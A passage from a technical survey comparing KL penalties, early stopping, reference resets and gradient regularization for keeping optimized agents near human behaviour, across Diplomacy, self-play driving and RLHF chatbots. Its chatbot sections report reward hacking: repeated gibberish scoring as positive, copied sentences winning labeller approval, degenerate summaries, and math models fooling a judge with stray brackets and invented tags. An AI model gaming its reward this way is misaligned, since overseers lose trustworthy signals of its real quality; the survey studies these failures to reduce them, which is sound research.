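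The results were very different in seven-player Diplomacy, where the researchers put one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier agent built on networks trained on human games, and the "human start" agent began self-play from such networks.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
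| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human start | 2.2% |

The second training run makes it unlikely that DORA simply learned seven-player Diplomacy less well because it is a harder game. Two agents trained by the same method each did very well among copies of themselves but badly when they played each other. They had apparently settled on different sets of conventions, neither of which matched the human one.

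### piKL: a price on unusual moves

Jacob and colleagues designed a search method, piKL, that keeps an agent near human conventions. The reference policy τ is an imitation model trained on human games (they call it the anchor policy). Each player i has a modified reward:

$$\tilde u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i).$$

Here u is the ordinary expected reward, and π₋ᵢ denotes the policies of the other six players. The divergence is again in its usual direction, so moves that people never make incur a large penalty.

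The exponential formula can't give the answer in one step, since the value of each action depends on what the others do, and they are choosing too. piKL therefore works by repetition. Before each turn, a policy network trained on human games proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, where an action is a full set of orders. A second network estimates how any combination of actions would turn out. In each round of the calculation, every player draws an action from their current policy, and the program works out what each alternative would have earned against the others' draws. If Qᵗ⁻¹(a) is the average of these results for action a so far, the policy in round t is

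$$\pi^t(a)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}(a)+\lambda\log\tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1}+\lambda}\right).$$

The temperature κ adds randomness to the early rounds and shrinks towards zero. Once κ is negligible, the right-hand side becomes τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), which is the exponential formula with penalty weight λ. When λ is zero, the rule no longer depends on the human policy and becomes hedge, a standard method for approximating an equilibrium.

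Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, which makes λ easy to interpret. Suppose people choose one action 10,000 times less often than another. At λ = 0.1, the agent is equally likely to choose either action only if the rarer one scores 0.92 higher, which is almost the full range. At λ = 0.001, a difference of 0.009 is enough.

### What happens as λ changes

Jacob and colleagues measured how often each agent's most probable order matched the order a human player chose, and how well the agent scored against six copies of the imitation model. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and was about 6% more accurate. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

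A light penalty seems to have improved play slightly. In a mixed pool of eight agents, piKL at λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, the best search without a penalty 31.3%, and the imitation model 7.9%. Each figure has a standard error of under a point, so the 1.6-point gap between the first two could be chance. The comparison also understates what human data contributed, because even the search without a penalty used networks trained on human games, both to choose which actions to consider and to evaluate them.

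In chess and Go, imitation models of strong players are weaker than the players they imitate, probably because they learn a player's first impressions better than the player's calculations. Jacob and colleagues added a small tree search, with a human-trained policy as τ. This raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. The search also won more than 85% of its games against the imitation model. People try to win, so an agent that never calculates is a poor model of them, and some optimization makes it more human.

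### Diplodocus and the tournament

piKL adds the penalty when an agent chooses its moves. In Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, the penalty also applies during self-play training. They replaced the single λ with a range of values, a method they call DiL-piKL. In each round of the calculation, every player draws a λ at random. A high value stands for someone who plays by habit, and a low one for someone who calculates more.

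The resulting agent, Diplodocus, chooses its own actions with a low value. While planning a turn, it assumes that the other players' values range from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the first turn it uses 0.0001 for itself. At that weight, an action that people choose 10,000 times less often needs less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra score. The penalty therefore hardly restrains Diplodocus's choice among its candidate actions. Its main effect at this stage is to keep the predictions about the other six players realistic, which is hard to explain on the restraint reading. (Training did use stronger penalties, and these shaped the candidates.)

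The 2022 study also included the most relevant controls. DNVI began self-play with networks trained on human games, but was not penalized afterwards for departing from human play. DNVI-NPU differed only in that a frozen human policy continued to propose the actions in training games. BRBot learned to do as well as possible against six imitation models. Bakhtin and colleagues tested all three in a pool of other agents, many based on human play, and then entered four agents in a tournament with people.

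| Agent | Use of human play in training | Average score among other agents | Average score among people | Tournament rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty, λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty, λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Opponents are imitation models | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DNVI-NPU | Human start, human proposals | 20% | not entered | – |
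| DNVI | Human start only | 15% | not entered | – |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32 |

Starting from human play helped DNVI little by the end of training. It grew steadily worse at predicting human moves, and its final score was only two points above DORA's. Self-play did not favor human conventions, because any convention works among copies that share it. Freezing the proposals, as in DNVI-NPU, slowed this drift and recovered part of the loss. Diplodocus-High improved its score while still predicting human moves well.

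Regularizing towards a uniform policy would not have had the same effect, because a uniform policy favours neither of two equally good arrangements. Jacob and colleagues point out that piKL with a uniform reference converges towards a known model of players who make random errors, more often when the errors do them little harm.

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which. The organizers paid the players by the hour instead of by result, so that nobody had a reason to collude. The ranking covers the 43 participants, human and machine, who played at least five games. Each agent played 50 games, and the standard errors are about four points. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best human players or clearly better than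 BRBot. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance.

Three expert players also reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with, though one of them thought Diplodocus-Low very weak. They complained that DORA started fights with too many neighbours at once and didn't expect people to take revenge. BRBot gave support to everybody, including orders that made no sense, which may have worked on imitation models but looked desperate to an expert. One reviewer found that some of Diplodocus-Low's moves were stronger than a human's and that no human would be expected to play them, so the human reference had not limited it to familiar play.

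Unlike the rewards in lens and drug design, the Diplomacy score captures the whole objective. But it contains no information about how people respond to an attack or an offer of help, which can be learned from the game records. This supports the knowledge reading, as long as "expertise" includes ordinary habits whose only advantage over the alternatives is that everyone shares them.

### Does a self-taught driver need human data?

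Driving combines both problems. Nobody can write a complete reward for good driving, and a driver also has to fit in with other people. The law sets some conventions, such as which side of the road to use, but mostly leaves out others, such as how small a gap a driver may pull into. Self-taught cars may drive very close together, since each can predict its copies perfectly.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated cars on 200 recorded traffic scenes of nine seconds each. A car earned 1 point for coming within two metres of its goal in time, and nothing for anything else. If it hit another car or left the road, the simulator removed it. They left out the usual terms for safe distances and road rules on purpose, so that these could emerge from human data. The data were 30 minutes of driving,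 from which they trained an imitation model τ. Their method, human-regularized PPO, adds a penalty to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO and minimizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi),\qquad \lambda=0.06.$$

L is PPO's ordinary training loss. They then tested the cars in 10,000 new scenes, both among their own copies and among recordings of human drivers.

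| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded drivers | Left the road among recorded drivers | Reached the goal among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 14.1% | 14.4% | 19.1% | 44.0% |
| Self-play without penalty | 8.9% | 27.3% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 9.3% | 76.3% |

Without the penalty, the collision rate tripled when human drivers replaced the copies, much as DORA's score collapsed among human-like agents. With the penalty, the rate still more than doubled, but to little more than half the unpenalized rate. The penalized cars kept more distance from others and followed paths much closer to the recorded drivers' paths. They also learned to ignore many of the imitation model's mistakes, although they left the road slightly more often than the unpenalized cars.

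However, a recorded driver can't brake for a car that turns up in an unexpected place, so the test penalizes any unusual driving, even when a real person could easily have handled it. Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge this. They also leave open whether a KL penalty can make up for terms missing from the reward, a problem that doesn't arise in games with a known score. Their choice of the reversed divergence adds to the doubt, because it only lightly penalizes a manoeuvre that people never make, provided the car also keeps doing what people normally do. This suits a search for good Go moves better than it suits a reward that ignores almost everything about driving.

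Vinitsky also co-wrote the strongest evidence on the other side, *Robust autonomy emerges from self-play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025). Its system, Gigaflow, used no human driving data. According to *SHRED* (2026), Gigaflow trained a single policy for cars, pedestrians and cyclists through massive-scale self-play, and varied their behaviour by giving the agents different settings. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites its main result, more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road.

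That figure comes from traffic made up of the policy's own copies. DORA was also very successful among its copies, so the distance between incidents is better evidence of reliability than of compatibility with people. But *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes Gigaflow's driving as naturalistic as well as robust, whereas DORA's play was nothing like a human's. This may be because the road constrains drivers more than the Diplomacy board constrains players. Lanes, momentum and the consequences of a crash rule out most strange arrangements, while an alliance can take almost any form. The same paper reports that Cornelisse and Vinitsky's later self-play agents, trained on thousands of scenes, reached their goals more than 99% of the time with very few collisions, so some of the failures in the 2024 study may have come from too little training.

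Some later work on driving uses human data, and some does without it. *SPACeR* (2025) accepts that large-scale self-play produces robust drivers, but argues that they diverge from human behaviour and may not coordinate safely with people. It adds a reward for driving that is likely under a large model of human traffic. The title of *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) suggests a similar position. *SHRED* trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together without any human recordings, giving each type its own physics, rewards and goals. This requires designers to specify more of the knowledge by hand.

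*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with public software, aimed at use in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting policies didn't match Gigaflow's performance, and the study examines which traffic rules they learned and where they drove differently from people. Neither distance between crashes nor similarity to a recording directly measures whether people can share a road with such a car. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest a better test, in which the policies drive in virtual reality among people who can brake, hesitate or wave the other car through.

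## Chatbots trained on human preferences: the penalty compared with stopping early

A driving simulator can at least detect a crash, but no comparable rule separates good answers from bad ones in conversation, so chatbot developers learn the proxy reward from people's choices. They start from a language model trained on human text, and the original method adds a KL penalty for diverging from that model. Researchers have since compared this penalty with stopping training early and with restraints that don't refer to human text.

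### Learning a reward from comparisons

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI developed much of the method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They began with GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Given a passage from a book, GPT-2 wrote four continuations, and labellers chose the most cheerful one or, in another task, the most vividly descriptive. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write continuations that the reward model scored highly. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% to 88% of the time.

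Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the method for summaries of posts on Reddit, with two summaries in each comparison. If people preferred summary y₁ of a post x to summary y₀, the reward model r learns by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

As with the chemists' critic at Novartis, only differences in score matter. If one summary scores one point higher than another, the reward model predicts that 73% of people will prefer it. With a three-point difference, the prediction rises to 95%.

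Both teams then trained the language model on the KL-penalized objective from the first section, using the reward model's score as the proxy reward. As the reference, Stiennon and colleagues used an imitation model trained on summaries that people had written of their own posts.

Both papers say the penalty is there to keep the output varied and to keep it similar to the texts the reward model was trained on. The second reason belongs to the restraint reading. Ziegler and colleagues add a third, which belongs to the knowledge reading. Their labellers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

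### What the reference contributed

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty, using a reward from a classifier that had learned to recognize positive product reviews. The model continued every passage with nearly the same string, which began "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this text as 99.97% likely to be positive.

Another experiment replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, which amounts to the first section's test of using an uninformative reference. The model wrote more varied gibberish that got the same score. Rewarding randomness therefore didn't prevent the absurd optimum, even though the model had started out writing ordinary English, and the reference had to contain information about English.

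A programming error showed how limited that information was. The error reversed the reward, while the penalty still pulled the model towards natural language. Because the labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write nothing else, even when given an innocent passage. The reference kept the text fluent, but the judgement of what was worth writing came entirely from the reward.

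The penalty also failed to prevent a subtler exploit. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiments, the trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively, probably because checking for copying is a quick way to judge accuracy. When training started from a model that had already imitated human summaries, copying fell to 6% and 30%. These summaries read more like a person's, but the researchers judged only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 26 of 30 for the model that copied.

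### Over-optimized summaries

Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers more closely and got much better results. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times as large.

Researchers tested how far they could optimize against an early version of a reward model by training summarization policies with different penalty weights. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, people liked the summaries less and less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

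The most heavily optimized summaries are absurd. In one post, somebody's landlord hadn't repaired a broken fridge for a month. The summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended, after some swearing, with a misspelt plea for help. The summaries of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics and another about a roommate's rent were much like it. All the summaries still gave the rough gist of the post.

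That policy had moved about 250 nats from the reference. A summary had about 50 tokens, so this is 5 nats per token, which means the typical token was about 150 times as likely under the policy as under the reference.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether the reference, the imitation model, could be used to tell good summaries from bad ones. In pairs of summaries by the trained models, the one to which the imitation model gave the higher probability matched people's preference no more than half the time. The reward models picked the preferred summary 62% of the time. Length may partly explain the imitation model's result, since shorter texts tend to be more probable and the labellers leaned towards longer ones. Still, among summaries that were already decent, closeness to human writing did not predict quality.

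### Measuring the true reward as divergence grows

Asking people to judge thousands of summaries at every stage of training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They defined the true reward as the score from this "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, and they used those labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained the language model against a proxy. Because the gold model can score any answer, they could track the true reward throughout training.

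They optimized with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm also used for the simulated cars, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/n, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as the starting model does. Its divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for a thousand samples and 10 nats for 60,000.

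Writing d for the square root of the divergence from the starting model, they found that these curves fit the true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. Their slopes reach zero at the peak, which is at d = a/2b for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. If the curves hold that far, best-of-n loses all its gains by four times the divergence at its peak, and reinforcement learning by about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to a thousand samples, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000.

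Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the true reward took longer to decline. A language model of 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one of 1.2 billion, but the true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise follow bell curves of equal width, the true reward keeps rising at half the proxy's rate. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may favour length far beyond the point where it helps. Errors with heavier tails than a bell curve are another possible cause of the decline.

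### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, with several different weights, the true reward at any given divergence was the same as without it. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, an effect they compare to early stopping.

The penalty gave a higher proxy reward than stopping early at the same divergence. The theory predicts this, because the penalized optimum has the highest proxy reward of all policies with its divergence. If another policy with that divergence had a higher proxy reward, it would also score higher on the penalized objective. In the experiment, the increase in proxy reward did not increase the true reward.

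This is the strongest evidence from the method's early years for the restraint reading. A KL penalty compares every answer with what a model of human writing would produce, while early stopping ends training without evaluating the answers. If comparing answers with human writing had conveyed expertise, the penalized policy should have been better than the early-stopped one at the same distance from the start.

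Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their unpenalized runs were also restrained, because PPO discourages large departures from a recent version of the policy. That indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty, and they didn't know why. The gold model also leaves out differences between what labellers choose and what people want, such as the labellers' fondness for copied sentences. Both kinds of run began from a model trained on human-written answers, so even a policy whose training was stopped early could retain some human expertise.

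The same rise and fall has since appeared in other methods. *Direct alignment* algorithms train no reward model. Instead, they invert the exponential formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, as β log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given question. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits these algorithms when another language model, GPT-4, judges quality. Correcting the algorithms' bias towards long answers didn't fix the over-optimization and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 curves as its closest precedent, and notes that they include no explicit law for the number of human comparisons.

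### The penalty as a Bayesian prior

In the same year as Gao and colleagues' experiment, Korbak and colleagues gave the penalty a more important role. In their Bayesian reading, described in the first section, the pretrained model is the prior, and the reward only updates it. If a chatbot must never swear, the right target distribution gives zero probability to every text with a swear word and keeps the pretrained model's relative probabilities for the rest. The rule doesn't cover grammar, facts or tone, so those have to come from the prior.

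They support this by comparing methods. Maximizing a reward without a divergence penalty makes language models degenerate. But generative distributional control, which moves the model towards a target distribution instead of maximizing a reward, performs about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. They conclude that the standard recipe succeeds because it keeps the model close to a distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

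The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian result and notes that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping at a chosen divergence. Gao and colleagues themselves use the Bayesian view to suggest why larger language models don't over-optimize more. But the posterior is only as good as its evidence, which here is the proxy reward, taken at face value. If the reward model badly overrates pleas about landlords, a prior can make such texts rarer but can't correct the error, so the posterior will still contain too many of them.

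Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why the proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training. The exponential formula does give this relation in a simple case. If the proxy rewards of the starting model's texts follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best policy at penalty weight β has an average reward s²/β higher, at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²). The gain is therefore s√(2KL), or four standard deviations at 8 nats. But this derivation covers only fully trained policies, while the square-root relation holds from early in training.

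*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) still uses the Bayesian view, repeating the proof for whole sequences of states an agent passes through instead of single texts.

### Moving the reference during training

If the penalty only restrains the model, a reference without special human expertise should work as well. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used reference resets, a version of the first section's moving reference that comes from earlier work on reasoning models. The current policy becomes the new reference every 200 training steps, so after the first reset the penalty no longer pulls the model back towards the original, human-like reference.

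The experiment again used Reddit summaries, and it treated the scores of an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the true reward. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model scored higher than the human-written summary.

| Language model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
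| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the true reward by 8 to 16 points in three cases and made no real difference in the fourth. Resetting the reference in direct alignment changed the results by less than two points either way.

These gains are surprising because, as the first section showed, several rounds with resets should end at the same policy as one round with a proportionally weaker penalty. The proxy rewards were roughly consistent with this. After 1,200 steps, the smaller Pythia model had a similar proxy reward with resets at a weight of 0.3 and with a fixed reference at 0.06, but its true reward was much higher with resets. Neither gradually lowering the weight nor any fixed weight that Ackermann and colleagues tried matched that true reward.

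Two runs with the same theoretical end point and about the same proxy reward can differ greatly in true reward. The exponential formula describes where training would finish, but real training stops well before that, so the result depends on the path it takes. Resets also resemble PPO's indirect restraint, which Gao and colleagues had found more effective than the explicit penalty without knowing why.

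### Penalizing steep gradients

Ackermann and colleagues base their explanation on the gradient, which measures how fast the reward changes as the model's parameters change. After each reset, the gradient grew, then shrank as the reward levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward model's predictions about the current policy's answers became more accurate.

They argue that reward hacking often relies on sharp peaks in the proxy. For example, a language model used as a judge may give full marks to a wrong answer with a particular arrangement of brackets, and low marks if one bracket is missing. The true quality of two nearly identical answers can't differ much, so at least one of the scores must be wrong. A policy on such a peak tends to have a large gradient, because small changes to its parameters greatly reduce its reward.

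Part of the argument is a bound. Suppose that the true rewards of two answers at most a distance δ apart differ by no more than Lδ. Let P be the probability that two answers from the policy are this close and yet have proxy rewards more than K apart, where K is larger than Lδ. The reward model's prediction loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P.$$

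If Lδ is 0.5, K is 2 and 10% of pairs are of this kind, the excess is at least 0.013 nats. The minimum error is lower when there are fewer sharp pairs.

Gradient regularization applies this directly by training the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2,$$

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again. This adds little to the cost, because generating the answers takes far longer than updating the model. Nothing in the formula refers to human text or to the starting model.

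Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences and judged the results. They tuned the strength of each restraint and stopped every run early, using its win rate during training to choose when. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

| Parameters (Qwen 2.5) | Before reinforcement learning | No added restraint | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient penalty |
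|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty came first at every model size, though two of its leads over the KL penalty were under two points. In three runs of the whole process with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, while each method's result varied by more than ten points between runs. Resets came first in the run with the most accurate reward model.

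The KL penalty also beat early stopping alone in this table, by 4 to 9 points. This doesn't match the simple picture from Gao and colleagues' 2022 results, but it doesn't refute them, because the comparison isn't at equal divergence. The algorithms also differ, which may matter. Ackermann and colleagues made a single update from each batch of answers, which leaves out PPO's pull towards a recent policy. The 2022 experiments added the explicit penalty to that restraint, while here the penalty was the only restraint.

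The gap was larger when a language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. The judge had 1.5 billion parameters and access to the correct solution, and it scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of test problems the trained model got right, along with results for a reward based on a fixed rule.

| Reward and model size | Before reinforcement learning | No added restraint | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
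|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Fixed rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

When trained without restraint, the models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The larger model ended up far worse than it had started, and in the smaller one the gradient grew as the hacking began. With the fixed rule, the KL penalty helped neither model and lowered the smaller one's score by about eight points. Some developers have dropped this penalty for mathematics and code. The KL penalty was at a disadvantage because Ackermann and colleagues used a single weight taken from their earlier work. They didn't tune the strength of the gradient penalty either, but they tried two learning rates for it.

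Another result challenges the usual reason for staying near the reference, which is that the reward model should be most accurate on the starting model's answers because it learned from them. In a summarization experiment, strong gradient regularization made the reward model more accurate on the trained policy's answers than it had been on the starting model's. Neither the KL penalty nor resets produced this effect.

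### How far the evidence goes

Ackermann and colleagues point out several gaps in the theory. It assumes continuous actions with bell-shaped variation, whereas a language model chooses among separate tokens, and it needs a measure of distance between answers that nobody has defined for text. It also assumes that similar answers deserve similar rewards, which is doubtful in mathematics, where one digit can make an answer wrong. Finally, the penalty doesn't protect against a broad region where the proxy is wrong. It might steer the model there, and a small gradient would then be falsely reassuring. They didn't see this happen, but labellers who reward copied sentences in almost any summary seem likely to create such a region.

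The method's success also depends on details that the theory doesn't predict. The best-justified version generates new answers after the tiny parameter change, but in a test on summaries with the smaller Pythia model, it did worse than reusing the old answers at three of the four strengths. The best result in that test was 58.4%, below the 62.2% that the tuned KL penalty reached in the main comparison of summaries, although the runs may have differed in length. All the trained models had at most 3 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to current chatbots.

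Even so, the experiments show that a restraint with no reference to human text can do better than one based on it. This counts against a strong form of the knowledge reading, in which the model needs continual correction towards human writing to stay sensible. It doesn't show that human text is dispensable, because every run began with a model that already wrote readable English, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces. A model that started by producing random tokens would almost never write a sentence for the reward to strengthen.

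Starting from a model trained on human text isn't enough by itself, since Ziegler and colleagues' models started there and still ended up producing gibberish, with or without an entropy bonus. Their reward came from a small classifier trained on product reviews, and nothing in that training taught it to score nonsense lower. Ackermann and colleagues built their reward models from language models that could already write answers, and trained them on judgements of whole answers. Such reward models probably contain much of the knowledge of language that the reference once had to supply. The more the reward captures, the less a human reference can add, and the more its remaining benefit comes from limiting how far training changes the model.

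## Absurd policies that stay close to the reference

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy can exclude an absurd policy only if that policy is far from the reference. An absurd policy can stay close if the proxy reward has a few enormous errors, or if the reference is an imitation model that gives some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take. Two papers from 2024 work out how close it can stay.

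### Rare outputs with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. Its results depend on how quickly large errors become rare among the reference policy's outputs. Errors are light-tailed if the chance of an error above t shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, such as e⁻ᵗ, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential.

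Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², which is a heavy tail. Choose a large t, and take a policy that produces outputs with errors above t with a total probability of 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference. Each of those outputs has an error of more than t, so the mean proxy reward rises by at least about 10. (The actual figure is about 20, because errors beyond t average 2t.) Writing p for 10/t and q for 1/t², the policy's divergence from the reference is

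$$\mathrm{KL}=p\,\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\,\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

At t = 10,000, p is 0.001 and q is one in 100 million. The first term is 0.001 × log 100,000, or 0.0115, and the second is about −0.001, so the policy gains its 10 points for about 0.01 nats. Going further out makes the same gain cheaper still, but only if the tail is heavy:

| t | Share of outputs with errors above t | KL cost if the tail is 1/t² (nats) | KL cost if the tail is e⁻ᵗ (nats) |
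|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.0105 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.00 |

With an exponential tail, the log-ratio between the two policies grows as fast as t, which cancels the reduction in KL divergence from choosing these outputs less often. Gaining 10 points then always requires about 10 nats. With the 1/t² tail, a policy can gain 1,000 points with about 0.002 nats by choosing these outputs with probability 1,000/t instead of 10/t and setting t to 10 million. Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, for any gain and any KL limit above zero. The result also applies to language models because their reward depends only on the finished text.

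No finite penalty weight β solves the problem when the reward has a heavy tail. The exponential formula divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, and a heavy tail makes that average infinite for every β. There is then no best policy, because for any policy another scores higher. In the three-action example, by contrast, doubling β cut the absurd action's probability to under 1%.

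The policy at t = 10,000 still behaves like the reference 99.9% of the time. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average ends up about where it started, and nearly all the apparent progress is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" overstates it a little, since training usually just achieves nothing. The result could be worse if the rare outputs are themselves dangerous, because the policy produces them 100,000 times as often as the reference does. A quantilizer with q = 1% would produce them at most 100 times as often.

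### Do reward models make errors that large?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, OpenAssistant's (1.4 billion parameters) and Starling (7 billion), by scoring 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts by a Llama chatbot. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, which has a light tail, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

Random samples seldom include the extremes, so they also searched directly for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one they found scored 2.24, against −0.33 for the chatbot's usual texts, and its log-probability under the chatbot was about −1,340. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chatbot but raise the average score by only 0.026 points. This suggests that reward models of the time weren't vulnerable to this kind of exploit, though the search covered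 only a tiny part of the possible strings and can't rule out a better one.

The paper also proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. In earlier chatbot experiments, though, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization continued. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors aren't independent of the true reward, but they also allow that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

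They give an example in which light tails are not enough. True quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact except for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, where it adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality. Yet among outputs that score above 6, mediocre ones with large positive noise outnumber excellent ones by more than a million to one. However high the required score, the average quality of the selected outputs rises by less than one standard deviation. In an online discussion of the result, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one reader objected that nobody can predict much without assuming that the proxy's error is independent of quality. That seems right as a criticism of general theorems, and it makes measurements of particular reward models more valuable.

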